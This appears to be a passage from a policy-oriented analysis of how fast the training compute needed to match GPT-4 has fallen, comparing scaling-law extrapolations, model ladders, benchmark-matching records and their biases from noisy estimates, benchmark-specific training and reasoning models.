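The 21,400-fold figure is extrapolated from very small models. According to Epoch AI, the largest transformer run used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the curves extend five or six orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even the 26-fold gap seems to need some extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss, more than any of the LSTM runs used.

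To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues held the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The central estimate for 2023 in this analysis was 3,360-fold, and these changes moved it as low as 485-fold and as high as 35,860-fold. The statistical errors on the slopes are far smaller than 25%, but they only measure how well a straight line fits the small models. They don't account for the possibility that the line bends at larger scales, or that better settings would have helped the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues raise the second possibility because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs.

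Other estimates of the transformer's advantage are much lower. Ho and colleagues estimated it from their historical data as 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 at the larger scale. Their formula lets gains accumulate with time, so the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer may be counted there as general progress over time. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates a 10-fold to 50-fold advantage for large models from a review of published results. There is good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but estimates of its size at GPT-4's level are close to guesses. Settling the matter would require training a very large LSTM, which nobody has much reason to do.

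Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago also ran their own experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. They sorted innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Three innovations of the first kind (layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training.

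The 3.5-fold gain is probably too high for a regulator that counts FLOP, because FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. The experiments also used a single model size, so the sorting relies heavily on the literature. Still, Josephson points out that developers can use relatively little compute to find and test innovations that work at any scale.

More recent experiments give a slow rate for small models. *pretraining progress is mostly data* combined the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on them with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute needed for a given test score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, mostly because of better data. This is close to the 1.6 a year from the GPT-2 reproductions, but both estimates largely miss methods that help only large models. The forum post *The nature of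 LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose writer disclaims any expertise, reaches a similar estimate from the literature, that better learning algorithms have raised compute efficiency no more than about 10-fold since 2018, or 30% a year.

### Training a ladder of small models

A regulator doesn't need a historical rate at all. It can take a good current recipe and forecast directly how much compute that recipe needs to match GPT-4:

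1. Fix the model design, training settings and data, and decide whether the data may include text from stronger models.
2. Train a "ladder" of small models of several sizes, each on several amounts of text.
3. Fit the loss formula to the results.
4. Train one larger model and check that its result matches the forecast.
5. Extend the curve to GPT-4's level and find the combination of size and data that reaches it with the least compute.

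The learning rate needs tuning at every model size. If the larger models on the ladder are badly tuned, the curve will be too flat and the forecast too high.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the work involved. The team trained 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used these to forecast the results of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

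Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models together. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100, that is about 3,600 H100-hours, or $7,000 to $11,000 at the rental prices used earlier. A single run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about 200 times as much. Small models often use chips less efficiently, so the actual cost of the ladder might be somewhat higher, but a regulator could easily afford to train one every year and with several recipes.

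Extrapolating as far as GPT-4 is a bigger problem than the price. The largest model on the ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much. If matching GPT-4 now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, a forecast from the same ladder would have to extrapolate by a factor of 500. Extending the ladder to 10²² FLOP would cut this to 100, and its largest model would still cost only about $14,000 to $21,000.

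### GPT-4's missing loss

The simplest target for the curve would be GPT-4's own loss, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what that is on a text that others can use to test their models. The 1.83 from the loss formula is not a substitute.

Even if OpenAI published a number, the comparison would take some care. Models cut text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens will have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. Bhagia and colleagues avoid this by dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Some texts are also harder to predict than others. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of the irreducible loss between 1.68 and 2.01 for two collections of web pages, a range more than twice as wide as the 0.14 that matters at GPT-4's scale. A model trained on text similar to the test text also has an advantage that has little to do with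 its general ability. For this reason, *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares test scores instead of losses.

That leaves a regulator with GPT-4's published test scores, such as its 86.4% on MMLU. The regulator must then use the ladder to predict scores, which is harder than predicting loss.

### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with the skill a test measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research showing that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in test scores, and that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably.

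Bhagia and colleagues use two steps to predict a model's score on a test. They first use the loss formula to predict a "task loss", which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into the share of questions the model gets right. That share is close to random guessing for weak models, rises quickly over a middle range as task loss falls, and levels off near 100%.

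The forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the true score on four of eight tests, including MMLU. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. The two science tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, had some of the largest errors. Errors tended to be larger on tests whose results fluctuated towards the end of a small model's training, so a regulator could identify some unreliable tests before forecasting. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the task loss and predicted scores directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points.

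The good result on MMLU doesn't translate directly into a score like GPT-4's, because Bhagia and colleagues used an easier format. They scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave to its text. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, and the ladder models were too small.

Predicting scores directly from compute can work when the extrapolation is shorter. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 points. The fit left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56%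 for S-shaped curves over 66 tests and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the forecasts. Scores rose steadily with scale on some of those tests, levelled off on others and fell on a few, so no single formula fits them all.

Hard tests pose a different problem, because small models score near zero on them, so there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models help. In one version, a model sees the beginning of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has been given the solution influences each token the small model writes. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. The paper fits one curve for score as a function of both compute and help, then sets the help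 to zero to predict the score on the ordinary test.

They tested this method on Delphi, a public ladder of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest model solved 25.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. An ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed this score by 13 points, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. With the stronger model's help, a curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points, even though the largest model used a thousand times more compute. The stronger model helps only during the test, so a regulator can use this method even when it wants the independent reproduction cost.

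The result is promising, but it covers only one large model, which scored far below GPT-4's 92.0% on the same test. GPT-4's training data also included part of GSM8K's training set. A ladder trained only on general text would therefore overstate the compute needed to match GPT-4's score, unless the regulator also trained its own models on similar problems.

An error of a few points in a forecast test score can still mean a large error in estimated compute. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecast that is 3 points off then gives a compute estimate that is off by a factor of 2, and one that is 13 points off gives an estimate that is off by a factor of 20. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, where scores barely rise, the same errors in score lead to even larger errors in compute. A regulator should therefore use several tests on which GPT-4 scored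 well above chance but well below 100%. It could also spend $140,000 to $210,000 on a run of 10²³ FLOP to measure the forecast's error before extending it to 10²⁴.

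## What does comparing later, smaller models with GPT-4 give?

Benchmark matching means finding the released model that matches GPT-4 with the least training compute. It is the cheapest of the three methods because developers have already paid for the training. It gives an upper bound on the compute needed, but the bound is probably loose because developers rarely try to match GPT-4 with as little compute as possible.

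### Record-low models at each score

Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.) He went through these steps:

1. Take each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database. Scher corrected a few entries he thought were wrong and kept only estimates marked "Confident" or "Likely".
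2. Take each model's score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and its index was then an average of ten benchmarks.
3. Set score levels at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65. At each level, put the models that reach it in order of release and keep every one that used less compute than all the earlier ones.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these record-setters' compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level.
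5. Combine the slopes into one rate.

| Score level | Models that reach it | Record-setters | Period | Fall in compute per year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
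| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |

Levels 50, 55 and 60 had only two record-setters each, released within eight weeks of each other, so Scher gave them no weight. Level 65 had only one record-setter and therefore no slope.

At the median slope, the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, halving every 2.9 months. The weighted mean is a 57-fold fall each year, which Scher rounds to 60, with a halving time of two months. He chose the weights by judgement, favouring levels with many record-setters.

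The weighted mean depends heavily on level 45. It drops from 57-fold to 25-fold without that level, and to 17-fold, close to the median, without level 25 as well. The median depends on which compute estimates are included. It is 13-fold with only the "Confident" ones and 70-fold with all of them. Scher, who doesn't take either headline number at face value, also considers other research and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, according to MIRI. He previously expected 3-fold, the rate from the 2024 study of older language models.

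### The level that GPT-4 passes

For a regulator interested in GPT-4, level 20 is more relevant than an average over all levels, because GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index. Level 20 has the slowest fall in the table. It is also where GPT-4 makes the most sense as a starting point. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass levels 5, 10 and 15 too, but only because the data contain few weaker models from before 2023. Some of the missing models probably reached those levels earlier and with less compute.

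If the line for level 20 starts at GPT-4's estimated compute in March 2023 and falls 8.6-fold a year, then by mid-July 2025, 2.33 years later, it has reached

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.6²·³³ ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a 150-fold reduction. At the speed and rental prices used earlier, a run of this size would take about 97,000 H100-hours and cost $190,000 to $290,000.

A fitted line can pass some way above or below the models it describes, so it's worth checking the last record-setter directly. The final records at levels 20 and 25 both date from 15 July 2025. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated the analysis with Scher, pointed to EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a small model from the South Korean company LG, as a key model on the level-25 line. It is almost certainly the last record-setter at level 20 too. Because it passes 25, it is also above GPT-4's 21.5.

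The model has 1.2 billion parameters, so by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule it would have had to train on 19 trillion tokens to use 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it trained on 13 trillion, as GPT-4 reportedly did, it used 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. About 10²³ FLOP therefore seems a fair round estimate of the least training compute used to match GPT-4 as of July 2025.

The match is startling because GPT-4 reportedly has 1,500 times as many parameters as the smaller model, and Shah had "no idea what's going on with that model". The largest Delphi model from the previous section also used 10²³ FLOP, yet it scored far below GPT-4 on grade-school math problems. So 10²³ FLOP isn't enough to match GPT-4's scores with just any training data. A small model released in 2025 may well have learned from larger ones or been trained on material close to the tests. The figure is therefore best read as the compute needed to match GPT-4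 on one particular set of benchmarks with help from larger models.

There is also reason to think 10²³ FLOP is too high. Developers often train small models on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose again that EXAONE was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 11,000 per parameter. DeepMind's loss formula predicts a loss of 2.11 for such a model, and predicts that a model with the best balance of size and data would reach the same loss with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of what EXAONE used. Given the formula's weaknesses, this is only a rough indication of how loose the bound might be.

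The lowest compute of any matching model is at least more stable than the rate. With only "Confident" compute estimates, GPT-4 drops out of the data and the level-20 line starts in July 2024. It still ends in July 2025, but compute now falls 40-fold a year instead of 8.6-fold. The level-25 line covers the same twelve months and falls 210-fold. A line that starts with an inefficient model will be steep, whatever happens later. A regulator can avoid this problem by reporting the lowest compute without the rate.

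No model had broken the July record at level 20 when Scher last updated his data on 17 December 2025. If the required compute had kept falling 8.6-fold a year, it would have dropped by a factor of 2.5 in those five months. The lack of a new record isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, though, because the eight records had come about four months apart on average. If the match was genuine, the July record remains a valid upper bound in late 2026, since a developer could train the same model again.

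### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

An average of ten benchmarks only allows a fair comparison between models tested on all ten. Researchers rarely run new tests on old models, and old tests stop being informative once most models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. (Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of older language models, and Shah is one of the co-authors of the new paper.) They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

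score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, and GPT-5's is 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60, GPT-4 should therefore score 50%, and GPT-5 should score 74% if α is 1 or 96% if α is 3.

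They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the capability scores, on a different scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

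This scale lets a researcher compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them through shared benchmarks. But it reduces each model to a single number. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicts and worse on one that involves images, so a model with GPT-4's overall capability may be weaker than GPT-4 at whatever a regulator is worried about.

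### A rate in two steps

To get a rate of progress from these capabilities, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The two are estimated separately. If a developer trains several sizes of a model with the same recipe, *b* stays the same, so the differences in capability between the sizes can be used to estimate *k*. Three such families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* is 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to capability.

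Once they have *k*, they can calculate *b* for any model with a known capability and compute. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while *b* rises by that much, ln *F* has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

A small error in *k* has a large effect on the rate because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range across the families is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

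They also estimated *k* from all models at once, which gives a larger *k* of 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.1–6.5). But models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from methods to compute and underestimates the rate.

Another problem for a regulator is that the 6-fold estimate describes how methods improved among the best models, while the formula assumes that an improvement cuts compute by the same factor at every scale. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers suggests that the factor depends on scale, but the paper says it doesn't have enough data to check.

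### Direct observation and a joint fit

An analysis in the paper's appendix is closer to what the regulator needs, and to Scher's analysis. Ho and colleagues divide the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 wide. In each band, they find the first model with a compute estimate and every later model that set a new low for compute. They fit a line if there are at least three of these models. The rates from ten bands range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

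The band from 1.4 to 1.7 contains twelve models, including GPT-4, and its rate is also about 10-fold. This is close to the 8.6-fold rate at Scher's level 20, although the two analyses measure capability differently. They are hardly independent, because they cover many of the same models and almost certainly use the same compute estimates. The band from 1.3 to 1.6, with GPT-4 at its upper edge, gives a rate of 300-fold. Moving the boundaries by a tenth of a unit, which is about two months of progress at the frontier, therefore changes the rate by a factor of 30.

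Ho and colleagues call this method quite unreliable and trust their 6-fold estimate more. Scher objects that the 6-fold estimate takes its *k* from only twelve models, so a shortage of data can't be the reason to prefer it. He is right, and the direct method also answers the question about catch-up without assuming a formula. But Shah replies that the real warning sign is how widely the results vary, and that seems right too. The band and the level around GPT-4 happen to give moderate results, which alone wouldn't justify choosing them. The better reason for a regulator to choose them is that GPT-4 is the reference model.

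A third analysis in the paper fits compute and release date together:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b* × (years since the earliest model) 

A joint fit to all the models with compute estimates gives a 20-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability (95% interval 7–40). A similar regression on the ECI, by one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, also gave about 20-fold. It gave about 30-fold when limited to models that set a record for compute efficiency at release. A joint fit also can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of methods, and the paper includes it mainly as a check.

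In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a much lower estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 3.5-fold a year. They use a different measure of capability, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. They use the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to estimate how much the horizon grows with compute alone, and attribute the rest of the historical growth to better methods. Like the 6-fold estimate, theirs describes progress at the frontier, so it doesn't contradict a faster rate for developers who are catching up.

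In a review for Epoch AI of these and other estimates, Ho settles on a gain of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from one day to the next. Unlike most of the estimates he reviews, it is meant to include both the compute and the gains of post-training. In one example, he compares two models instead of fitting lines to a handful of record-setting models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. From how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models, Ho estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

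### Extending a rate to the present

A regulator could use one of these rates to estimate the compute needed to match GPT-4 now, starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. The table does this for three rates, up to July 2025 and up to November 2026, 3.7 years after GPT-4's release.

| Fall per year | Compute in July 2025 | Compute in November 2026 | Time needed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
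| 3-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days on 1,000 H100s |
| 10-fold | 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 months on one H100 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 hours on one H100 |

In July 2025, the least compute known to match GPT-4 was about 10²³ FLOP. For that date, the 3-fold rate gives an estimate 16 times too high, and the 60-fold rate gives one almost 70 times too low. The 10-fold rate fits, as expected, because it comes from much the same models.

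By November 2026 the estimates differ by a factor of 65,000. The lowest is less compute than Karpathy used in 2024 to reproduce the smallest GPT-2. Even the middle estimate is hard to believe, because it is only twice the compute of the largest model in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, and the models in that ladder were too weak to answer multiple-choice questions by picking a letter.

The rates for most of Scher's levels come from a year or less of data. When a new technique arrives in such a period, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, the fitted trend includes the compute it saves. Compounding the rate means assuming that developers will find an equally good technique every year, and that it will work on ever smaller models.

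If a regulator has to extrapolate, it should start from the latest match, in July 2025, instead of from GPT-4. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP, it reaches 6 × 10²¹ FLOP 15 months later, in October 2026. With Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold, the estimate runs from 8 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²² FLOP. That range is still wide, spanning a factor of about 50, but the same interval applied from March 2023 would span a factor of nearly 100,000. The top of the range is the most credible part, for the same reasons that count against the middle row of the table.

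### Two forecasts for September 2026

On 29 September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher and Shah each recorded a forecast of the least compute that, a year later, anyone would have used to train a model scoring 65.

| | Central forecast | Fall over the year | 80% interval |
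|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |

Scher remarked that the two forecasts turned out to be close after a long argument about methods. Shah added that this kind of forecast tends to overstate what he regards as real catch-up progress, so he expects the underlying rate to be slower than 13-fold.

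The date has now passed, but current index scores can't show whether the forecast was right. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so a 65 on the new version isn't equivalent to a 65 in 2025. Scher expected the mix of benchmarks to change, while Shah's forecast assumed that the index would behave predictably. To check the forecast, someone would have to run the 2025 version's ten benchmarks, with the same settings, on the small models released since then and estimate the training compute of those that reach 65.

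Even that would be a weak test of the competing rates. A 60-fold fall would have brought the compute down to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is at the very edge of Shah's interval and well inside Scher's. A 3-fold fall would have brought it down to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also inside Scher's interval but just outside Shah's.

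## How do noisy data, benchmark training and longer reasoning distort the comparison?

Shah expects catch-up progress to be slower than his forecast because developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks, test questions increasingly leak into training data, and more of the newer models reason at length before they answer. Errors in the compute estimates and differences between developers also distort the comparison. Some of these problems affect only the measured rate, but others also make the least compute known to match GPT-4 look lower than it is, which is worse for a regulator that tracks that figure.

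### Noise in the compute estimates

In benchmark matching, the lowest compute estimate at a score level is more likely than the others to be an underestimate. Suppose ten developers each match GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimates of their compute have a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 2 in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will usually be around 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost three times too low. If the typical error is a factor of 3, the lowest estimate will usually be around 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times too low.

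Noise can also look like progress. If one of the ten models comes out in January and the other nine over the rest of the year, the record will seem to fall almost threefold that year, even though every developer used the same compute. Overestimates have much less effect, because they matter only when the model is the first to reach a level and so sets the starting point of the line.

Early versions of Scher's analysis used Epoch AI's compute figures unchanged and gave much higher rates, such as 200-fold a year. The cause was a couple of entries that he now thinks were wrong, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He corrected the glaring errors, but smaller ones, such as an estimate that is off by a factor of 2, are harder to spot.

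A regulator can reduce the noise by recalculating the compute of each record-setting model from its published size and training data. Scher did this for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the more capable Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³. Compute fell 11-fold, a rate of 46-fold a year, so noisy estimates can't fully explain the high rates. But Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison doesn't show what is typical.

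The test scores are uncertain too. Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially those of older models, as estimates, and Scher couldn't find out how it made these estimates. When he used only data from July 2024 onwards, the weighted mean was 71-fold a year and the median 17-fold, close to his main results. This supports the overall rates but not GPT-4's score, because GPT-4 came out before July 2024. If its true score is 18 or 27 instead of 21.5, level 20 is the wrong level to match it to.

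### Wasteful starting points

Shah's main objection to the high rates was that they came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. When the next model reaches the same score with ordinary methods, the drop in compute looks like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Scher's figures, but training methods had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

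Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The estimated decline at level 45, which starts with Grok 3, still exceeded 3,000-fold a year without that model. Shah conceded that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the change in the mean was large, given that it probably came from Grok 3 alone. He preferred the median because a single outlier barely moves it, which seems sensible.

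Scher's main analysis leaves out Grok 4 because the estimate of its compute is too uncertain. Including it would have distorted the results far more. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold reduction in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

Missing models can bias the rate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, but it is left out because there is no good estimate of its compute, so the line starts too high and falls too steeply. If a company later matched an old score with very little compute but didn't disclose how much, the line would end too high and fall too slowly. Shah expects the second effect to be more common.

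He also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with wasteful models such as Grok 3 and with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator that has chosen GPT-4 as its reference needs only the second. Even that rate depends on individual models. When Scher removed one record-setting model at a time and refitted each line, the rate at level 20 ranged from 7.8-fold to 33-fold a year.

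### Unequal methods

Most statistical fits ignore differences between developers' methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the resulting error can go either way. He simplifies the loss formula so that only data matter:

ln *L* = ln *B* − β(ln *D* + ε) − *gt*

- *L* (loss), *D* (training tokens) and *B* are as in the full formula, and *t* is the time in years.
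- β is how much the logarithm of the loss falls when ln *D* rises by one.
- *g* is how much it falls each year as methods improve.
- ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average at that date.

The rate of progress, in terms of data saved, is *g* / β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they leave it out of the fit. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the estimate of β includes part of the effect of those methods, so it is too high and the estimated rate is too low. But a developer with good methods might stop at a modest amount of data because its model is already ahead of its rivals'. In that case the fit underestimates β and overestimates the rate.

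Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study of older language models, and set true progress at 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Whitfill's estimate that the 2024 study overstated progress ninefold comes from comparing values of β. Controlled experiments, in which methods stay fixed, give about 0.37, while the study's fit gave about 0.04. If a ninefold error applied to the study's whole growth rate, a 2.7-fold fall in compute each year would shrink to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. The study attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its data, and the two values could differ for many other reasons.

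Scher's lines avoid this bias because they don't estimate the effect of compute, but any gap between two developers appears in them as progress over time. Suppose one company always needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and another always needs 10²³. If the second releases its model six months after the first, the line falls 100-fold a year, although neither company has improved. Whitfill recommends experiments that deliberately vary the compute or the methods, which a regulator could do in its own training runs.

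### Training for the test

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still prepare a model for the kind of question on the test, for instance by including multiple-choice exercises. To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared base models (those not yet tuned for chat) from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports started to mention such preparation. The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

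They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems with solutions. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

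Practice also recreated the lead among older models, which scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K with practice than without it. Another experiment changed the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when the test scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave to its text, but they led by 11 to 12 points when they had to pick from a list of options. MMLU normally uses the list format, and the newer models' lead on it disappeared when answers were scored by probability instead. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

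The older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to rise above random guessing on MMLU without practice, but 23 times less, 5.6 × 10²⁰, after 64,000 practice examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score at each amount of compute, and the improvement since November 2023 was about six times smaller when all models were given practice.

According to Epoch AI's review, tuning for benchmarks is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. The sixfold reduction suggests that a larger correction is needed, at least for MMLU and GSM8K. The study found similar results for 36 chat models and on five other benchmarks, but it predates the small reasoning models of 2025 that set Scher's latest records.

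A regulator could correct for benchmark training by giving every model the same training on similar tasks before testing it, which would also show what a developer can get out of a model with little extra effort. The regulator can't do this with GPT-4 unless OpenAI cooperates, because the model's parameters aren't public. A more practical option is to write new questions, put them in several formats and give them to both models.

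Scher's index is also biased against GPT-4 because it gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to multi-step tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. GPT-4's score of 21.5 therefore probably understates its general ability, so the score is too easy to match.

### Reasoning at length

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words, before they answer. This lets a developer reach a given score with less training compute by using more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs to answer. Scher counted only training compute and used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting.

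Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this effect in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's models to their training compute, and used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its actual training compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

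They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be the product of a roughly threefold gain from each. With extended reasoning, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a creative writing test barely improved.

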